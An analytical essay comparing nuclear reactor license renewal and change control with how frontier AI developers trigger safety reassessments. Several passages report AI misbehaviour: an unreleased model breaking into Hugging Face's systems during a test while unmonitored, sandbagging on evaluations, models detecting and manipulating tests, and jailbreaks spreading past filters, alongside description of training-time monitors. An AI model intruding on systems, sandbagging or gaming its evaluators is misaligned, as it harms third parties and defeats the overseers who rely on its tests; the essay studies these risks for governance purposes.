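Executive Order 14300 gives the NRC no more than 12 months to decide whether an existing reactor may keep running. In 2007 a renewal review typically took 22 months without a hearing, and the agency expected it to take 30 months with one. The limit cuts the 22-month figure by nearly half and may make it hard to complete a contested hearing in time.

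Experience is the main argument for moving faster. The NRC has reviewed dozens of applications, and its catalogues cover most of the aging effects that owners have to manage. It had also already studied operation to 80 years at plants similar to two under review in 2026. Robinson, in South Carolina, has a three-loop Westinghouse reactor like those at Surry and North Anna, and Hatch has boiling-water reactors similar to Peach Bottom's. Bowen and colleagues see no sign so far that second renewals raise difficult or novel safety issues, though they note that experience is limited.

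But plants of similar design can age differently. One may have poor coatings on its buried pipes or a history of leaks that the other lacks. A reviewer learns about such differences from the plant's own records, and the 2007 audit found that reviewers with nearly twice as much time often did not search those records. A deadline also makes it harder to wait for late evidence, such as the vessel test results at Diablo Canyon.

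Political pressure could make NRC staff less willing to take extra time. The Trump administration has fired a commissioner and subjected the agency's actions to White House review. According to Bowen and colleagues, an administration official reportedly told the NRC to "rubber stamp" reactor designs that the Department of Energy had already licensed. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, confirmed the remark to Congress but said the agency would not do that. The remark concerned new reactors, but the staff who review renewals work for the same agency.

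A faster review can be as good as a slower one. The Inspector General's staff found useful questions in about five hours at each site, which would fit easily into 12 months. If standard programs require less checking than before, reviewers could spend some of the time saved on plant records.

### Designing a better audit

Another audit could check whether reviewers do this. The 2007 audit does not give a reliable error rate for renewals in general, because the auditors did not choose the applications at random and mostly graded the staff's written reports, which may be better or worse than the reviews they describe.

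Auditors could instead choose 60 aging management programs at random from recent renewals and search the plants' records themselves. If they found no serious problem the NRC had missed, they could be 95 percent confident that reviewers were missing such problems in fewer than about 5 percent of programs. This assumes the auditors would recognize a serious problem if they saw one. The work would probably cost far less than the $4 million the NRC typically spent on a single renewal review in 2007.

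Even this kind of audit would find only problems that someone at the plant had recorded. It would have missed the thinning pipe at Mihama, which had no measurements on file.

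## How far the practice can guide the reassessment of AI models

AI developers also have to decide when a change requires them to revisit an old safety assessment, but they mostly write the criteria and judge the results themselves. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models, and four more have joined since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. These voluntary policies later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

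### How a model changes after release

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. The weights do not wear out as vessel steel does. But what people can do with a model may change after release in several ways:

- The developer trains it further, or lets customers do so (fine-tuning).
- Someone gives it new tools, such as a web browser, or writes software that helps it work through long tasks.
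- More people use it, or they let it work longer on each task.
- The developer changes the safeguards, or users find a way around them, known as a jailbreak.

Some of these changes are cheap. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving a finished model. They estimated that most raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The models they studied are long out of date, so the figure is only of historical interest.

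Even without retraining, users can get a model to succeed at a task more often than its evaluation indicated. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 5 percent of attempts. A user who lets it try 20 times, and can tell when it has succeeded, has about a 64 percent chance of getting a working result (1 − 0.95^20), if the attempts are independent. An evaluator who allowed one attempt per task would have reported a success rate of 5 percent.

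Developers have made this kind of mistake. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts and prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may later do.

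Some findings apply only to a model and its tools together. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the Astra model at the highest cyber capability level in the company's framework. This meant that, "with the right tools and access", Astra could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to attack them without human direction. The same weights with fewer tools might not meet the threshold.

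### What triggers a new assessment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out triggers of their own, in different words from OpenAI's.

| Company | Trigger for a new assessment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public release of a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analyzed; also a general risk report every 3 to 6 months | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and the plans that follow from it |
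| Google | A later version with "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", if the increase could also undermine the case for accepting the risk | An "appropriate governance function" inside the company |
| OpenAI | A new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold; top management decides on deployment |

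Anthropic also has a trigger for models it uses only internally. If it determines that such a model could pose risks from sabotage by the model or from automated research that "significantly exceed" those it has already analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

The law adds some outside requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Under the framework, OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a riskier use of the model, and a serious incident.

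The European Commission's guidelines on modified models address a different question: when a company that changes someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties for the result. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute, and few modifications are likely to come close. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, and adding a tool may require no training.

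California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The law leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A reactor's owner also judges its own changes under the change rule, but it must use eight criteria that the NRC wrote and apply to the agency if a change fails any of them.

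### Writing down what will expire

License renewal starts from a list of calculations that assumed 40 years of service. An AI developer could keep a similar list in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. New tools or new users change the context even if the weights stay the same. The list for a hypothetical model might begin like this:

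| Invented assumption | What would end it |
|---|---|
| The model cannot run code | The developer adds a tool that runs code |
| No known technique raises its score on a hacking test above 60 | Someone finds a better technique, or six months pass |
| Filters stop nearly all harmful requests | A user discovers a jailbreak |
| Only 200 vetted companies have access | The developer opens access to the public |

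Asking for safety cases is fairly new in AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough. It counted fine-tuning as part of development, so a safety case would have to cover that too.

Some AI developers already follow parts of this practice. OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Google prepares a safety case when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and may revise the case in response to incidents and other monitoring after release.

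These updates depend on someone noticing that a condition has changed, so the second row of the invented list has a fixed date that applies regardless. OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The exemption for unchanged capabilities is sensible if OpenAI retests the model with current techniques, but if it relies on old scores, it could miss the changes that a periodic check should find.

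Checks can also come too often to be done well. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It had just finished one round three days late and wanted to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", meaning hurried attempts to find out what a model can do. The reason is fair, but more can change between checks when the interval is longer, as with a longer reactor license.

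A list of assumptions also omits whatever nobody recognized as an assumption. In 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Someone would have had to record the assumption that the model was too weak to need monitoring before a review could check whether it still held.

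### Comparing each change with the right baseline

Google's two-part test is closer to the nuclear change rule than other companies' triggers for reassessment. Google typically compares versions of a model after each new round of training, using general benchmarks and sometimes quick tests for dangerous abilities. It does a full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Words such as "meaningful" and "material" leave as much to judgment as the NRC's "more than a minimal increase".

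The baseline may matter more than the wording. Under the NRC's dose criterion, an owner recalculates the allowance after each change, so a series of acceptable changes can use up much of the original gap between the calculated dose and the limit. Google prevents this by comparing each new model version with the last one that had a full assessment.

Suppose a model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability, the threshold is 80, and a full assessment is due after a rise of more than 10 points. Eight updates each add 4 points. A developer that compares each update with the previous one will never see a rise of more than 4, and the model will reach 82 without a full assessment. A developer that compares it with the last assessed version will do a full assessment at the third update, when the score reaches 62. (These scores are invented.)

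Google's test is based only on capability, so a decision to give more people access to the same model would not meet it. OpenAI's framework covers this case because it applies to significant changes in deployment conditions, such as "enabling finetuning, releasing weights, or significant new features", that make the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable.

Like American reactor owners, OpenAI treats most changes as minor. If a model is below OpenAI's "High" threshold, fine-tuned or compressed versions of it ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This saves effort, but it relies on the company being able to detect such a rise. At San Onofre, the owner's evaluation could not reveal the vibration problem because it relied on a faulty flow model. A quick automated test would similarly mislead a developer if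 it failed to bring out a model's new ability.

Outsiders have little chance to catch such an error at an AI company. In the nuclear industry, NRC inspectors examine a sample of the changes that plant owners have approved for themselves. Anthropic plans to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's policy, welcomes several changes in the latest version but complains of "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

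### Increasing capability in steps

Vermont Yankee's owner raised the reactor's power in small steps and paused when strain readings reached limits it had set beforehand. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar approach. In August the company put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it tested smaller runs. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release.

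OpenAI now also monitors its more capable models during training and evaluation. Automated detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems for investigation. If those systems find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the training or evaluation unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

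This resembles the hourly checks at Vermont Yankee, except that engineers there could calculate the strain reading that corresponded to the steel's fatigue limit, and they used it to decide whether to stop or continue. OpenAI said that it wanted more evidence of alignment (that the model behaves as its developers intend) before starting the largest run, but it did not specify a measured result that would be enough.

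Small steps are also less informative if a danger can appear suddenly. At Quad Cities, an 18 percent uprate set off a resonance that a much smaller uprate might not have. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale, so that evaluations would give warning before a model reached a dangerous level. The company found that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" and relied on rough predictions instead. In 2024 it considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

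Developers have one advantage over reactor owners. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can withdraw a bad update within hours, whereas reducing a reactor's power can't undo 20 years of neutron damage. A developer that publishes the model's weights loses this advantage because it can't recall the copies.

### Testing ahead of ordinary use

The steel samples in a surveillance capsule receive neutrons faster than the vessel wall, so they can give early warning of embrittlement. An AI developer can get a similar warning by having experts push a model harder than ordinary users do.

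OpenAI tests its models at their most capable settings, with the best surrounding software available, and uses versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests. If it plans to publish a model's weights, it should also test what attackers could achieve by fine-tuning the model. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical capability levels to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

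When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. If the model is far from that level and its risks are still acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. Vermont Yankee's owner similarly raised its strain limits after obtaining better measurements. In both cases, the change is justified only if the new evidence is better than the old, because the company has an interest in continuing.

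Engineers can calculate how far a surveillance capsule's radiation exposure is ahead of the vessel wall's, but nobody can calculate how far expert testing of an AI model is ahead of what users discover. Two weeks of expert testing might reveal what users would take six months to discover, or users might find a better technique the next day.

Unlike a steel bar, an AI model may behave differently because someone is testing it. OpenAI's list of risks to study includes "sandbagging", in which a model's test results differ significantly from its performance under real conditions. Where OpenAI finds this problem, it plans either to use methods that overcome it or to assume a pessimistic upper bound. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its recommended standard on sabotage by AI systems, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".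 More tests of the same kind would not solve that problem, so developers would need other evidence, such as the model's internal activity or its behavior in real use.

### Thresholds without a common scale

Reactor limits mostly apply to physical quantities. Two laboratories that measure the same cladding temperature should get nearly the same number, and the regulation sets the limit at 2,200°F for both. AI developers describe their thresholds in words, and the words differ even when the danger is the same. Each of the three companies, for example, has a threshold for models that could automate AI research:

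- Anthropic's applies if models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI research probably doubles the pace of progress.
- Google's applies if a model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" at roughly comparable cost.
- OpenAI's applies if a model is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, for several months.

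A model that could replace every researcher at four times their cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's. Without a common unit, nobody can say how much margin a model has below either threshold.

Developers also find it difficult to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under a version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025, the company could release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the relevant research threshold, but said that ruling out that the model had crossed it was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage instead of relying only on that judgment. Later that month it rewrote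 its policy to rely more on arguments for safety than on fixed levels of safeguards.

Nuclear limits are less exact than this comparison suggests, since 2,200°F is not a known point of failure and "reasonable assurance" has no numerical cutoff. When the evidence was unclear at Yankee Rowe, the owner had to prove that the vessel was safe or close the plant.

AI developers sometimes apply a similar burden of proof to themselves. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In August 2026, it tightened security for the model Astra on preliminary evidence, before formally placing it at the critical level. OpenAI also said government agencies and selected safety organizations would test the model. A developer can follow this approach without an agreed scale, though it still has to decide how much doubt is enough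 to act on.

### Attackers and shared weaknesses

In a reactor, margin shrinks when the load on a barrier rises or the barrier weakens. One could compare a more capable model to a higher load and its safeguards to the barrier. But unlike steam pressing on the tubes of a steam generator, people who want to misuse a model look for the weakest point in its safeguards and tell others when they find it.

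Suppose a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests in testing. If users sent 10,000 such requests without learning from one another, about 10 would get through. If one of those 10 users published a method that worked half the time, and everyone else then used it, thousands could get through. The developer would not have changed the model or the filter, and the test result would have been correct on the day of the test. (The numbers are invented.)

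To calculate fatigue, a plant owner can count past startups and assume future ones will be similar. Past attacks on an AI model are much less useful for predicting future ones. For this reason, Anthropic says it cannot guarantee its protections against "continually adaptive attackers".

Nuclear engineers deal with unpredictable failures partly through defense in depth. OpenAI has adopted the idea and relies on monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards that reinforce one another. It has designed its networks so that compromising one component is not enough to open a path to the internet.

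OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If a model and the one monitoring it come from similar training, they may share a weakness, just as contaminated fuel can disable both of a plant's diesel generators. Monitoring by a similar model should therefore count for less than monitoring by an independent system. Anthropic sees the same danger in safety assessments. Once AI systems do much of the analysis behind these assessments, it recommends checking whether the systems could have manipulated the evidence.

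### Whether nuclear approvals were any better

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, makes one of the few direct comparisons with nuclear power. The company wants developers to prepare structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It argues that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

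One reply is that nuclear reviewers missed problems too. The NRC and its expert committee approved the Quad Cities uprate without foreseeing the resonance that broke the steam dryer. The agency also approved a flow meter that led several plants to exceed their licensed power, and for years nobody recognized the signs of the hole in the Davis-Besse vessel head. If a safety case had to anticipate every failure, the nuclear industry would not have produced a satisfactory one either.

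This reply shows that an imperfect process can still be useful, but reactor operators are better placed than AI developers to recover from a surprise and learn from it. After the unexpected dryer damage at Quad Cities, the reactor still had its containment and emergency cooling, and the operators could return to a power level at which it had run for decades. Other plants with similar dryers could stay much the same while they learned from the damage. An AI developer that learns from an incident with one model may be about to release a more capable one, to which the lesson applies only partly.

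OpenAI's argument is therefore strongest when applied to evidence from past operation. It is much weaker when applied to the basic practices of listing assumptions, recording changes and setting conditions for a pause. Developers can follow these practices without predicting how the next model will behave, and they have more reason to do so when the technology is less predictable.

### Weeks instead of years

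Another common objection to the comparison is speed. An owner may wait a year or more for the NRC to approve an uprate, while an AI developer may update a model several times in that period. A developer that sought a full outside review of every update would spend most of its time waiting.

But reactors also change all the time. American owners screen roughly nine changes per reactor each week, and they can keep up because a short written test identifies the few that may matter. Anthropic, in its recommendations for the AI industry, suggests that a developer could also save work by covering a broad category of models with one analysis instead of preparing a new one for each release.

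The harder problem is that some evidence takes time to collect, whatever the rules. OpenAI runs automated tests before every covered release and adds slower studies, such as laboratory experiments on biological risks, when its advisory group wants more evidence. If an experiment takes three months and the developer replaces the model every two months, the result will always describe an old model. The developer could still apply the result to the next model if it had good evidence about how the two differ, much as a plant owner combines data from an old capsule with a formula for embrittlement. Otherwise it would have to slow its releases or limit what the new model may do until the experiment is finished.

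### Limits that depend on competitors

A reactor's acceptance limit does not depend on how hot other plants run, but AI companies do take one another's behavior into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models.

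Anthropic's original policy made a firmer promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI recounts. The February 2026 version separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

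That may be right about the effect of one company pausing alone, but it makes the threshold a weaker limit. When a company can move its limit in response to what others do, a result below the limit does not show that the absolute risk is low. Anthropic partly acknowledges this by promising to say when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk. If it relies heavily on comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and an independent trust must also approve the risk report.

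Reactor owners do not face this problem in the same form, because the NRC applies the same cladding limits to every owner and can shut down a plant that exceeds them. Anthropic itself says third parties should probably decide which AI developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.
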